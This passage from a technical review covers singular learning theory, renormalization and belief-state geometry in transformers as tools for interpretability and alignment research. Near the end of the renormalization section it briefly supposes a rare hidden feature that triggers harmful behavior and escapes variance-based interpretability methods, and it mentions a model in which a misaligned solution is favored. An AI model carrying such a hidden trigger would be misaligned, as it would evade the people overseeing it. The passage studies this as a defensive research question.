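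Vaintrob had taken the limiting value of λ to be 64 and concluded that λ̂ would reach it only with an astronomical amount of data. Watanabe and Ben Gerraty, a PhD candidate at the University of Melbourne who works on SLT, pointed out that 64 was wrong. Kurumadani's counting rule, which is exact here, gives a value between 5.5 and 6 for 128 units. Vaintrob conceded the error in the comments but maintained that the underlying problem remained.

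A rough calculation supports Vaintrob on this point. As n grows, most of the volume comes from networks whose input weights shrink like n^(−1/46). Halving these weights takes 2⁴⁶ (about 7 × 10¹³) times as many examples, so convergence to the limit is extremely slow even with the correct λ.

Gerraty also objected that the problem isn't general. In two-layer linear networks, even with a softmax function applied to the output, λ can be independent of the width, so the data needed to reach the limit doesn't have to grow exponentially with the width. Vaintrob agreed that linear networks have a much lower λ. The amount of data a network needs before SLT applies therefore depends on the architecture and the task, and we can't infer from the tanh example how much language models need.

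### Factoring a matrix without a gap

Vaintrob's other example in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* is learning two matrices whose product equals a given matrix W. The two matrices form a two-layer linear network. The problem is also a simplified model of LoRA, which fine-tunes large models by training pairs of small matrices. The posterior depends only on the singular values of W, which measure how strongly W stretches its input in different directions.

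If some singular values are exactly zero, SLT gives a correct formula for the free energy once n is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero singular value. In real networks, though, most singular values roughly follow a power law, sᵢ = i^(−α), with α around 0.3 to 0.5, and none of them is exactly zero. Applying SLT would require choosing a cutoff and treating all smaller values as zero.

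Suppose there are 1,000 singular values, α is 0.5 and the cutoff comes after the hundredth. Then s₁₀₀ = 0.1 and s₁₀₁ ≈ 0.0995. To detect the hundredth value clearly, n must be much larger than 1/s₁₀₀² = 100. But for the next value to be negligible, n must be much smaller than 1/s₁₀₁² = 101. No n satisfies both conditions, and moving the cutoff doesn't help because neighboring values are always close together. The discarded values also make up a substantial share of the sum of squares, 31% when α = 0.5 and 63% when α = 0.3. As n grows, more singular values start to matter, so λ doesn't stay constant over any range of n.

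Vaintrob considers this example particularly damaging for SLT, and the lack of a gap is a serious problem for any approximation that needs one. Vaintrob also claims that SLT predicts the wrong growth of the free energy here, but leaves out most of the mathematics. The essay suggests two ways SLT might avoid these problems. LoRA may be a poor model of learning in general, or the important structure may lie in the singular values that don't follow the power law. If a few singular values were much larger than the rest, there would be a gap below them.

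Ji and colleagues' results for the billion-parameter Pythia model point in the same direction, since the curvatures of its loss had no gap either.

### Grokking as a choice between solutions

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) propose that grokking occurs when a network moves from a memorizing solution with a high LLC to a generalizing one with a low LLC. They use SLT to explain which solution the posterior prefers, and training dynamics to explain when the network reaches it.

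In their main experiment, they trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. The estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell as the networks began to generalize, even though they estimated it from training data alone. The sum of the loss's curvatures followed a similar path until the networks had generalized, then rose while the LLC kept falling. The LLC estimate therefore measures something that this standard quantity does not.

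Their formulas fit the proposal less well. For a network with K hidden units, the LLC of a memorizing solution is between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK, and that of a generic generalizing solution is ½K(3p − 1). With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the LLC is between about 2,800 and 27,100 for memorizing solutions and about 80,900 for the generalizing solution, so the theory would favor memorization. Cullen and colleagues allow that trained networks may use fewer distinct neurons than they have, which would lower the LLC. But a network would have to use fewer than about 344 of its 1,024 neurons for its LLC to fall below even the top of the memorizing range. The claim that generalizing solutions have a lower LLC therefore depends on either the measured curves or this unconfirmed assumption.

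The figure of 80,900 is also only slightly below 81,400, the value for a regular model with the same number of parameters. The difference comes from one scaling symmetry per neuron, like the one in ReLU networks. Vaintrob expects small architectural corrections like this, and it's much too small to explain a strong preference for one solution.

Cullen and colleagues also found that the final LLC grows in proportion to the width of the network, even though networks of every width they tried generalized. This doesn't distinguish their SLT formula from mean-field theory, which also predicts it because every neuron adds about the same amount of free energy. The amount per neuron could distinguish them, since it is (3p − 1)/2 in the SLT formula and an integral that depends on the noise and the data in mean-field theory. That test would need reliable absolute values of the LLC, and current samplers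 are better at ranking LLCs than at estimating their absolute values.

Vaintrob's position also seems to have softened. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* accepts that a version of the singular account is true and useful for highly symmetric tasks in shallow quadratic networks, the type Cullen and colleagues studied. It also makes an exception for models with up to about 20 parameters.

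### Results that don't depend on singularities

Most of the experimental results don't depend on who is right. λ̂ is a posterior average of the loss, and a susceptibility is a posterior covariance. Both are well defined whether or not the loss has a singularity, and physicists measure similar quantities in systems without one. Baker and colleagues' detection of the induction circuit, Hoogland and colleagues' stages, Wang and colleagues' comparisons of attention heads, and the retraining experiments would remain valid either way. Vaintrob praises several of these results and objects only to the claim that singularities explain them.

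The critique is more serious for predictions that treat λ as a constant. In the earlier example with solutions A and B, the switch at about 9,100 examples depended on both having fixed values of λ. If λ̂ changes with n, an estimate made at one amount of data can't safely be extrapolated to another. In Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' model of misalignment, a simple misaligned solution could still be favored because of its larger volume, but a developer couldn't then use one LLC measurement to calculate how much data would reverse the outcome.

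Vaintrob would like researchers to describe their measurements in ordinary physics terms, such as free energy and heat capacity. Some work on SLT already does this. In *Thermodynamic Characterizations of Singular Bayesian Models*, Plummer (2025) shows that the singular fluctuation, Watanabe's second quantity, is a specific heat. It measures how much the loss varies across the posterior.

Vaintrob still expects singularities to matter in some parts of a network, such as the few frequencies that a modular addition network uses. They might become visible once researchers account for the bulk of less interesting parameters and describe the network with fewer variables. Renormalization is a standard method in physics for reducing a system in this way.

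## Renormalization as a model of neural networks

Renormalization removes the fine detail of a system step by step, adjusting the description each time so that it still predicts large-scale behavior. Physicists use it to work out how a magnet behaves from the behavior of its atoms. For more than a decade, some physicists have suspected that deep networks do something similar when they turn pixels or words into more abstract features. The idea matters for safety because nobody can check every detail of a large network, and in physics renormalization can show which details can be ignored.

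### Removing half of a magnet

The one-dimensional Ising model is a chain of spins, tiny magnets that each point up (+1) or down (−1). Neighboring spins tend to agree. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to e^(KS), where S is the sum of the products of neighboring spins and K is the coupling strength relative to the temperature. At K = 0 the spins are independent, and at K = 1 neighbors agree 88% of the time.

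Suppose a spin s sits between spins a and b. To remove s from the description, we add up the weights for its two possible values:

e^(K(a+b)) + e^(−K(a+b))

The total is e^(2K) + e^(−2K) if a and b agree and 2 if they don't. The spins a and b therefore behave like neighbors with a new coupling K′, where e^(2K′) is the ratio of these two totals. Some algebra turns this into

tanh K′ = tanh² K

Removing every second spin in this way leaves another Ising chain with half as many spins. If we treat the new spacing as one unit of length, we can repeat the step as often as we like.

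| Steps | Distance between neighbors, in original units | K | Neighbors that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 79% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 56% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.013 | 51% |

The shorter chains describe their remaining spins exactly. In the original chain, spins two places apart really do agree 79% of the time.

A fixed point is a description that another step leaves unchanged. This chain has one at K = 0, where the spins are independent, and one at infinite K, where they all agree. A variable is relevant at a fixed point if a small change in it grows with each step, irrelevant if the change shrinks, and marginal if it does neither. Near infinite K, the share of neighbors that disagree roughly doubles at every step, so that share is relevant. Near K = 0, each step shrinks K to about K², so K is irrelevant.

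Renormalization can also make different systems identical. For example, if a chain's couplings alternate between 1.5 and 0.76, the rule becomes tanh K′ = tanh K₁ tanh K₂, and after one step every coupling is 0.66, just as if the chain had started with K = 1 throughout. Systems that differ in their details but flow to the same fixed point behave alike at large scales. Physicists call this universality, and it is why a crude model can make accurate predictions about a real material.

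The two-dimensional magnet has another fixed point, at a critical coupling of about 0.441 (a temperature of about 2.269 in the usual units). Weaker couplings flow toward 0 and stronger ones toward infinity. At the critical value, the magnet has patches of aligned spins of every size and looks statistically the same at every scale.

### Mehta and Schwab's mapping

Renormalizing a two-dimensional magnet exactly is much harder, because removing spins creates new couplings between distant ones. The physicist Leo Kadanoff developed an approximate method. It introduces new spins h to represent groups of the original spins v, along with a function T(v, h) that links them. If H(v) is the energy of the original spins, the energy H′(h) of the new ones follows from

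e^(−H′(h)) = Σᵥ e^(T(v,h) − H(v))

The step is exact if the sum of e^(T(v,h)) over all h equals 1 for every v. The old and new descriptions then have the same free energy. When physicists can't achieve this, they choose T to minimize the difference in free energy.

Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, pointed out that a restricted Boltzmann machine has the same ingredients. This early type of neural network has a layer of visible units v, which represent the data, and a layer of hidden units h, with connections only between the layers. The network gives each joint state the probability e^(−E(v,h))/Z, and training adjusts the energy function E until the distribution of the visible units approximates that of the data. Stacking these machines, so that the hidden units of one provide the data for the next, can produce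 a deep network.

If we set T = H − E, the sum in Kadanoff's formula becomes a sum of e^(−E(v,h)) over v, so the renormalized spins have exactly the same distribution as the hidden units. Mehta and Schwab note that this works for any energy function E.

The algebra is correct, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests. Kadanoff's exactness condition only requires e^T to be a probability distribution over h for each v. If the new spins were set by coin flips, they would satisfy this condition and leave the free energy unchanged, but they would contain no information about the original spins.

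*Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2020) makes a similar objection precise. Mehta and Schwab's equations describe the distributions of the visible units and the hidden units separately. This would prove that the two procedures are equivalent only if the separate distributions determined the joint distribution of both layers, and they don't. For example, if one visible and one hidden spin are each up half of the time, the hidden spin could always copy the visible one or ignore it completely, and the separate distributions would be the same in both cases. De Mello Koch and colleagues constructed a general version of this counterexample by multiplying the two distributions together, which removes every correlation between the layers.

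The mapping is a theorem about how to rewrite one formula as another. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained network keeps large-scale information and discards small-scale detail.

### Looking for renormalization in trained networks

Mehta and Schwab ran such an experiment on a 40 × 40 Ising magnet slightly above its critical temperature. They trained a stack of machines with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units, with no information about which spins were neighbors. Each hidden unit nevertheless came to depend on a compact patch of the magnet, and the patches were larger in higher layers. The network could reconstruct the broad features of a sample from the 25 units in the top layer.

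This looks like renormalization, in which each new spin stands for a block of old ones. But Mehta and Schwab had added a penalty that pushed most connections toward zero, so that each hidden unit would depend on only a few spins. The penalty explains why the patches were small, but not why they consisted of neighboring spins. A simpler explanation than renormalization may be that nearby spins are strongly correlated, so grouping them helps any network compress the data.

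De Mello Koch and colleagues looked for a more precise signature. If a hidden unit represents an average over a block, it should correlate strongly with the visible spins in that block and only weakly with the others. They first mapped these correlations for 32 × 32 magnets that they renormalized directly, averaging blocks of four spins to get 256 values and then averaging again to get 64. They then trained a stack of two machines with the same numbers of units.

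The trained stack produced similar bright spots, and the pattern's strength fell off with distance in roughly the same way. But the curves for the trained machines were shifted by an amount that de Mello Koch and colleagues couldn't explain. In a larger test, from 48 × 48 spins to 24 × 24 units, some hidden units also correlated with several separate patches.

The temperature test by de Mello Koch and colleagues supported the theory less. After one, two and three steps of block averaging, the estimated temperature was about 2.3, 4.8 and 11. In a trained stack of three machines, the estimate for magnets at or below the critical temperature jumped once to a high value and stayed there, while for warmer magnets it fell between the last two layers. They concluded that this calls into question whether each layer performs one step of renormalization.

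The mismatch for the colder magnets is even worse than the comparison suggests. Strictly, the distance from the critical temperature doubles at each step, so a magnet that starts below that temperature should get colder, but the trained stack made it hotter.

They also examined a separate proposal, in which a single trained machine repeatedly reconstructs its own output. Earlier researchers had found that this process drives samples toward the critical temperature, whereas renormalization drives them away from it. The samples reproduced the slow decay of correlations between spins in a critical magnet, which halve when the distance increases 16-fold. This agreement at large scales did not extend to small ones, because the samples failed to reproduce a second correlation that decays much faster and therefore depends on finer structure.

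All of these tests used magnets, for which physicists already know the right way to average, and relied on a type of network that engineers now rarely use. They show that a network can learn to group neighboring variables, but they give little reason to think that the layers of a modern language model carry out renormalization.

### Removing what a wide network can't learn

Later work studied the narrower question of how a theory of a trained network changes when one removes the parts of the output that the network can't learn. The answer is simplest for infinitely wide networks in the standard limit, which are equivalent to Gaussian process regression. Such a network learns a function that is a sum of fixed patterns called kernel modes. Each mode has an eigenvalue λ, which measures how strongly the mode appears in random networks.

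With n training examples and noise of variance σ², the network learns roughly a fraction

λ / (λ + σ²/n)

of each mode in the target function. If σ² = 1 and n = 100, it learns 91% of a mode with λ = 0.1, half of a mode with λ = 0.01, and 1% of a mode with λ = 0.0001.

Howard, Jefferson and colleagues (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, removed the modes one thin slice at a time, starting with the smallest eigenvalues and stopping at the first mode the network can learn. In the simplest case, each removal just adds noise:

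new σ² = old σ² + sum of the removed eigenvalues

Suppose there are 10,000 modes with λ = 0.0001. Each is negligible alone, but removing them all raises σ² from 1 to 2, so the network learns only a third of the mode with λ = 0.01. Deleting them without raising σ² would have given the wrong answer of one half.

This calculation goes beyond analogy, but it rests on several assumptions. The formula for σ² requires the values of the removed modes, across the data, to behave like Gaussian variables. If they don't, the extra noise can vary from one input to another. Howard and colleagues tested this in a model with a single input x and two modes, x and x² − 1. The target was a fifth-degree polynomial for which the usual theory gives an average prediction of zero. Their calculation gave a small slope instead, and simulations with 100 data points at a time showed this slope. They also gave a rough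 argument that recovers a known scaling law for how fast the error falls as the amount of data grows.

The approach has a serious weakness for alignment because the modes in this limit are fixed before training, so the network never develops new features, such as the waves that networks use to solve modular addition.

*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) moved slightly beyond this limit by adding a weak correction, which can represent finite width or a change in the loss. It also added the rescaling step that Howard and colleagues left out. This step is needed to compare the correction's strength before and after modes are removed, and so to decide whether the correction is relevant.

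In ordinary physics, a single exponent describes how fast a correction grows. A single exponent is not enough here, because the correction couples every mode to every other and the modes are discrete. Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore replaced the exponent with a range, which they call a scaling interval. For one choice of data, the range is 1.4 to 2.4, so halving the number of modes strengthens the correction's effect by a factor between 2^1.4 ≈ 2.6 and 2^2.4 ≈ 5.3. Both ends of the range are positive, so the correction is clearly relevant.

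More data makes more modes learnable, so the removal of unlearnable modes stops sooner and the correction grows less. Two networks that behave differently when trained on small data sets should therefore become more alike as the data grow, and both should approach the infinitely wide limit. Peraza Coppola and colleagues describe this as a form of universality. The result applies to networks that start close to that limit and are trained on data whose modes follow power laws. It doesn't imply that differently designed language models will end up with the same goals or even the same features.

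### Scale-aware interpretability

The most ambitious use of these ideas is the research agenda *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026). It proposes using renormalization to build tools that explain a network at a chosen level of detail and limit the effect of everything they leave out. It doesn't claim that neural networks meet the strict requirements of renormalization in physics. The agenda, which Vaintrob co-authored, takes up the hope of describing a network with fewer variables.

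They distinguish two kinds of renormalization. A network performs implicit renormalization by itself as it learns or processes data. Their clearest example is a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. The noise level acts as the scale. A very noisy image retains only its overall composition, and textures and edges appear as the noise falls. Text also has different scales, since the topic or the speaker's identity may stay the same over many pages while grammar and word choice change from word to word, but training a language model doesn't impose an order on these scales.

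Experiments provide some support for the diffusion example. Antonio Sclocchi and colleagues analyzed artificial data with a known hierarchy and predicted that when a diffusion model removes noise added to an image, the probability of recovering the image's original class falls to zero beyond a critical amount of noise. According to Greenspan and colleagues, experiments on real data confirmed this transition. This shows that the hierarchy of the data affects what the model does, though a sharp transition alone doesn't establish that the model performs renormalization.

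Researchers apply explicit renormalization to a trained network to understand it. Sparse autoencoders already provide a crude version. A small autoencoder might find one feature for scientists, and a larger one might split it into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. But the researcher chooses the number of features, which may not match the level of detail at which the network works. Autoencoders from different training runs can also find different features.

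Two methods from physics are more principled. Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel's method for physical systems summarizes a small region with a few variables, chosen to be as informative as possible about distant regions. A buffer between the small region and the distant ones excludes short-range correlations. This requirement, missing from Mehta and Schwab's mapping, rules out coin flips as summary variables because they would be useless for predicting anything far away. David Berman and colleagues instead rank directions in parameter space by Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in the parameters affects the model's predictions. They discard the directions that the data can't resolve, and have pruned a toy autoencoder this way.

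### A bound on discarded details

The property that Greenspan and colleagues care about most is separation of scales. Let c be the coarse features that an explanation keeps, d the details it discards, and X some behavior of interest, such as a measure of deception. Separation of scales means that

|X(c, d) − X(c, d′)| ≤ ε

for any two settings d and d′ of the details in a stated class. If ε is small enough, nobody needs to understand the details, because even hostile changes to them can't alter X by more than ε.

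The Ising chain has a property of this kind. At K = 1, the influence of one spin on another shrinks by a factor of tanh 1 ≈ 0.76 with each step along the chain. Fixing a spin up instead of down changes the average value of a spin 20 places away by only 0.009. The bound comes from locality, because each spin interacts directly only with its neighbors and its influence has to pass through every spin in between. Greenspan and colleagues hope to find coarse features in networks that screen off fine details in a similar way.

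A bound for a network would have to cover many details at once. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 features, each of which can change X by at most 0.001. If their effects are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, most of them cancel and the total is usually around 0.1 or less. If an attacker finds an input that makes them all push in the same direction, the total can reach 10. Methods that assume random fluctuations would give the estimate of 0.1, but a worst-case guarantee has to use 10.

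Greenspan and colleagues recognize this difference. They think a probabilistic bound is reasonably achievable and treat a strict bound on all the discarded components as the ideal. A probabilistic bound would still be useful, but weaker than the worst-case guarantee in their paper's title.

They propose two research products, following the example of sparse autoencoders. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic studied toy networks that stored more features than they had neurons, and within a year this work had led to sparse autoencoders for real language models.

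- The Toy Model of Renormalization would be a small network trained on artificial data with a known hierarchy. Researchers could check whether the network learns that hierarchy and whether they can prove a limit on the influence of its finest levels.
- The General Renormalization Tool would extract features at several scales from real models, as sparse autoencoders do at one scale, and ideally come with bounds on what it leaves out.

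The agenda only sketches these two products and leaves their development to future work. It contains no new experiments and no bounds for any network, so separation of scales in AI systems was still a goal when the agenda was published.

### No agreed scale, and no obvious distance

In a magnet, scale means length, but Peraza Coppola and colleagues write that machine learning has no precise notion of scale, let alone a standard one. The existing work supports their claim.

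| Setting | What counts as scale | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Ising chain | Distance between spins | Exact calculation |
| Stacked Boltzmann machines | Depth in the stack | Exact identity that doesn't require coarse-graining; mixed experimental results |
| Very wide networks | Eigenvalue of a mode | Approximate derivations; agreement in a small simulation |
| Pruning by Fisher information | How precisely the data determine a parameter | Derivation from Bayesian inference; toy experiments |
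| Diffusion models | Noise level | Analogy, with one confirmed prediction about the data's hierarchy |
| Language models | Length of text over which something stays constant | Analogy |
| Sparse autoencoders | Number of features | Analogy |

Greenspan and colleagues expect that a natural scale for networks, if there is one, will combine several of these. They note that different renormalization schemes in physics often lead to the same large-scale theory, so the choice might not have to be perfect. But this argument requires fixed points to exist, and they acknowledge that there is no fundamental reason for networks to have any.

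Locality is an even bigger problem, because the bound for the Ising chain depends on it. Nearby pixels are usually related, so distance has some meaning for images. In a transformer, attention can connect any token to any earlier one within its context, so distance along the text doesn't limit influence. An induction head, for example, can copy a name from much earlier in the text. Some other measure of distance might limit influence, such as how much two internal representations differ, but researchers would first have to show that influence falls off as that distance grows.

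A third difficulty is that some features shrink under coarse-graining but still have a decisive effect on large-scale behavior. Greenspan and colleagues warn of these features, which they call "dangerously irrelevant," a term from physics. For example, suppose a system settles at the value of m that minimizes −m² + um⁴. The minimum is at m² = 1/(2u), so if u shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0001, m grows from about 7 to about 71. If we set u to exactly 0 because it looks negligible, there is no minimum.

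A neural network could have a similar feature for a different reason. Suppose a feature is inactive on almost all inputs but takes the value 10 on one input in a million, where it triggers harmful behavior. Its variance is about 0.0001, compared with 1 for a typical feature, so a method that keeps the directions with the most variance would discard it. This may be the most important kind of feature to keep for alignment. Greenspan and colleagues propose choosing observables that constrain such features, but this requires knowing which kind of harmful behavior to measure. Methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs address the same problem more directly.

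There is also evidence that small components matter in ordinary use. In *Small singular values matter* (2025), Max Staats, Matthias Thamm and Bernd Rosenow compared the weight matrices of trained transformers with random matrices. They found signs of learning among the smallest singular values as well as the largest, and removing the smallest did more damage than removing values from the middle of the range. This is possible because a direction's contribution to the output is its singular value multiplied by the size of the input along it. A direction with a singular value of 0.1 and an input of 50 contributes 5, while one with a singular value of 1 and an input of 2 contributes only 2.

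This result rules out the simplest version of renormalization, in which one sorts the singular values of each matrix and discards the smallest, but not renormalization in general. Many spectra have no gap, which makes any cutoff harder to justify. Renormalization can handle this better than SLT can, because it moves the cutoff gradually and adjusts the rest of the theory, as Howard and colleagues did with σ². But tracking the average effect of the discarded modes is easier than limiting their worst effect.

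Greenspan and colleagues caution that their tool may require too much computation for the largest models, and that guarantees that hold in idealized cases may weaken in realistic ones. They propose to test separation of scales by disturbing the supposedly irrelevant directions and checking that the chosen behavior changes by no more than ε. A failed test could reveal a bad choice of scale, a badly placed cutoff or a dangerously irrelevant feature. Passing the test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because no finite set of disturbances includes every possible one. A guarantee would require a proof that influence decays, which researchers are most likely to find for small networks trained on data whose structure they know exactly. Research on belief states in transformers already uses such data.

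## Belief states inside transformers

When researchers design the process that generates the training data, they can calculate what an ideal predictor would have to remember and then look for that information inside a trained network. The calculation comes from computational mechanics, a branch of physics whose basic question is how much of the past a system must remember to predict the future as well as possible. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) traces the field back to methods for identifying chaos in turbulent fluids. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) describes it as a way to discover and measure patterns with tools from statistical physics.

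### What a predictor has to remember

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to always land heads. A coin that always lands heads is twice as likely to produce a head as a fair one, so after one head the probability of "always heads" is 2/3. After two heads it is 4/5. A single tail proves that the coin is fair.

| Flips so far | Probability of "always heads" | Probability that the next flip is heads |
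|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| One head | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Two heads | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| Three heads | 8/9 | 17/18 |
| Any sequence with a tail | 0 | 1/2 |

Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten flips, 1,023 contain a tail, and these all lead to the same predictions from then on. A predictor therefore only has to remember whether a tail has appeared. Computational mechanics puts two histories in the same group, called a causal state, if they give the same probabilities for the entire future. The paper *Computational Mechanics* proves that causal states are the smallest memory that allows accurate prediction.

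The coin is a simple hidden Markov process. Such a process moves at random among hidden states and emits a token with each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state, and this list of probabilities, η, is the belief state. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, starting in state i, emits token x and moves to state j. After the observer sees x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state

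η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing x. For the coin, a head turns (½, ½) into (½, ¼), and dividing by ¾ gives (⅔, ⅓).

### A fractal of beliefs

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looked for belief states in a small transformer. The paper's main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three letters. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 90% or moves to one of the other two, with probability 5% for each. It then emits the letter that belongs to the resulting state with probability 85%, or one of the other two letters, with probability 7.5% for each.

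Before any letters, the belief state is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). After an A it is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and after A and then B it is about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). After B and then A, the first two numbers are swapped, so the order of the letters matters.

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each observed letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle, pulled toward that letter's corner, and the next letter does the same to the result. There are three possible belief states after one letter, nine after two and as many as 59,049 after ten, and together they form a fractal. Simplex (2025), the research organization that Shai and Riechers founded, points out that this shape is very different from the training data, which are strings of letters.

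The transformer had four layers with one attention head each. It learned to predict the next letter in sequences of up to ten letters, without ever receiving the hidden states. At each position, a transformer has a list of numbers, 64 in this case, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Shai and colleagues took the residual stream after the last layer, a, and used linear regression to find a matrix W and a vector c that made Wa + c as close as possible to the correct belief state.

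The result closely matched the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02. Regression can find patterns that aren't really there, so they ran several controls:

- They fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The error was about the same.
- They shuffled the belief states so that each sequence had the wrong one. The regression then placed every point near the center of the triangle.
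- They repeated the analysis at earlier stages of training. The fractal emerged gradually and became more accurate as the network's predictions improved.

Mess3 has a weakness as a test, though. The probability that the next letter is A is 0.114 + 0.659b, where b is the current belief in A's state, and the same holds for B and C. Any network that predicts the next letter accurately must therefore contain enough information to draw the fractal, even if it tracks nothing further ahead.

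Their second process avoids this problem. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor has to remember it to get the third right. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between the 36 possible belief states well (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-bit predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). This is more convincing than the fractal because the network had kept information it didn't need for its next prediction. The belief states appeared only when all the layers were combined, not in any single layer.

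### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

Shai and colleagues had not tested how the network calculates its belief states. Bayes' rule updates beliefs sequentially, whereas an attention head processes all the earlier positions at once and adds up their contributions. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how belief updating changes under this restriction. The network starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier letter.

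In the version of Mess3 above, each correction is multiplied by 0.85 for each step back. After A and then B, the corrections give about (0.51, 0.63, −0.14) instead of the correct (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). A probability can't be negative, so the network has to fix this after the attention step.

The formula explained a second fractal, which appears in one-layer transformers just after attention and which the next processing step turns into the correct one. It also predicted how quickly the attention weights fall with distance. Principal component analysis revealed both fractals without any fitting to the correct beliefs. The derivation partly explains how the network computes its beliefs, though it covers only the Mess3 family and Simplex acknowledges that the match is imperfect.

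### Several processes at once

Belief states get very large when a process has several parts. If five processes with three states each run side by side, they have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, and beliefs about them vary in 242 dimensions. With eight such processes, beliefs would vary in 6,560 dimensions, too many for a residual stream with 4,096 numbers. But if the processes remain independent given the tokens, a network can track each one separately, using only two dimensions per process.

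In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five processes of this size, with each token combining the outputs of all five. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the networks' activity, whereas tracking the processes jointly would have needed 135. The networks had therefore learned to represent the five processes separately, although nothing in the tokens labeled them.

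The experimenters then replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes beliefs about the different processes correlated, so tracking them separately loses accuracy. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. Those trained with heavier noise expanded to more dimensions, but only later. This inductive bias toward tracking processes separately makes large models easier to interpret, but it may also make networks slow to learn weak connections between things that mostly vary independently.

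In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues extended this to two agents that respond to each other's actions. A linear readout recovered the network's belief about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced the belief about one agent with the belief that a different sequence would have produced. This moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to the correct predictions for the new belief, so the network was using these representations. The same intervention did not work for some other processes. Coarse-graining the agents' behavior can also destroy the separation between the two beliefs and force the network to use more dimensions.

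Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any joint process of this kind can be described as two agents in a feedback loop. The fact that data can be described in terms of agents is therefore not evidence that real agents produced the data.

### Links to scaling laws

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls, often as a power law, as quantities such as training time or text length increase. Belief updating can produce one of these laws by itself. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, trained transformers on flips of coins with evenly spaced biases. With many coins, the average loss above the unavoidable minimum is about 1/(2ℓ) after ℓ flips, so this excess halves whenever the number of flips doubles. The transformers' losses followed the theory, including its odd prediction that the loss on a fair coin rises at first, because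 the early flips make a biased coin seem more likely.

*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) studied training time instead. In 16 transformers trained on Mess3 for ten times as long as in the 2024 experiment, the excess loss and the error in the belief states both fell roughly as power laws. Farrugia-Roberts then trained one network for ten times longer still. Its belief error eventually rose again and began to level off, which suggests that the network was converging to an approximation of the Bayesian belief. A network of finite size can't represent these beliefs exactly. So far, the loss and the belief error have only been shown to be correlated, and better belief states may not be what lowers the loss.

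### Hidden processes in a language model's prompt

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved from toy networks to six open language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. Each prompt they used was a sequence of 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov processes. They didn't train the models on these processes, so a model had to work out the process and track its hidden state at the same time.

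Predictions stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 letters. After that, linear readouts recovered the belief states with R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. For two of the four families of processes, the models' activity consistently contained information about beliefs that the next-letter probabilities could not explain. Inserting a different belief state moved the output toward the predictions implied by that belief, while inserting a random one did not.

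These results are encouraging, but the high R² values make them look somewhat stronger than they are. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well. In three of the four families, readouts also scored surprisingly high on control sequences with no long-range structure. The final predictions of the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically only about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses the last three to five letters.

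### The value of predicting a structure in advance

Interpretability researchers usually find a structure in a network first and then look for an explanation. In the 2024 experiment, the theory gave a specific location for each of tens of thousands of letter sequences, and the regression had only 195 adjustable numbers to fit them. Such a detailed match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. It also gives developers reason to hope they could work out some of a network's internal structure from its training data alone.

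Computational mechanics implies that a perfect predictor must distinguish histories with different futures, but not that this information must be linearly readable from the network. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves their second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The theory therefore doesn't explain the linear representations found experimentally in networks trained by gradient descent.

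The structure also need not match the process that generated the data. Infinitely many hidden Markov processes can produce the same sequences, and Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent a minimal one. Simplex also reports networks whose "beliefs" are more compact quantities, like those in quantum theory, rather than probabilities. A readout may therefore recover something useful for prediction that a person would not recognize as a fact about the world.

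### Natural language and goals

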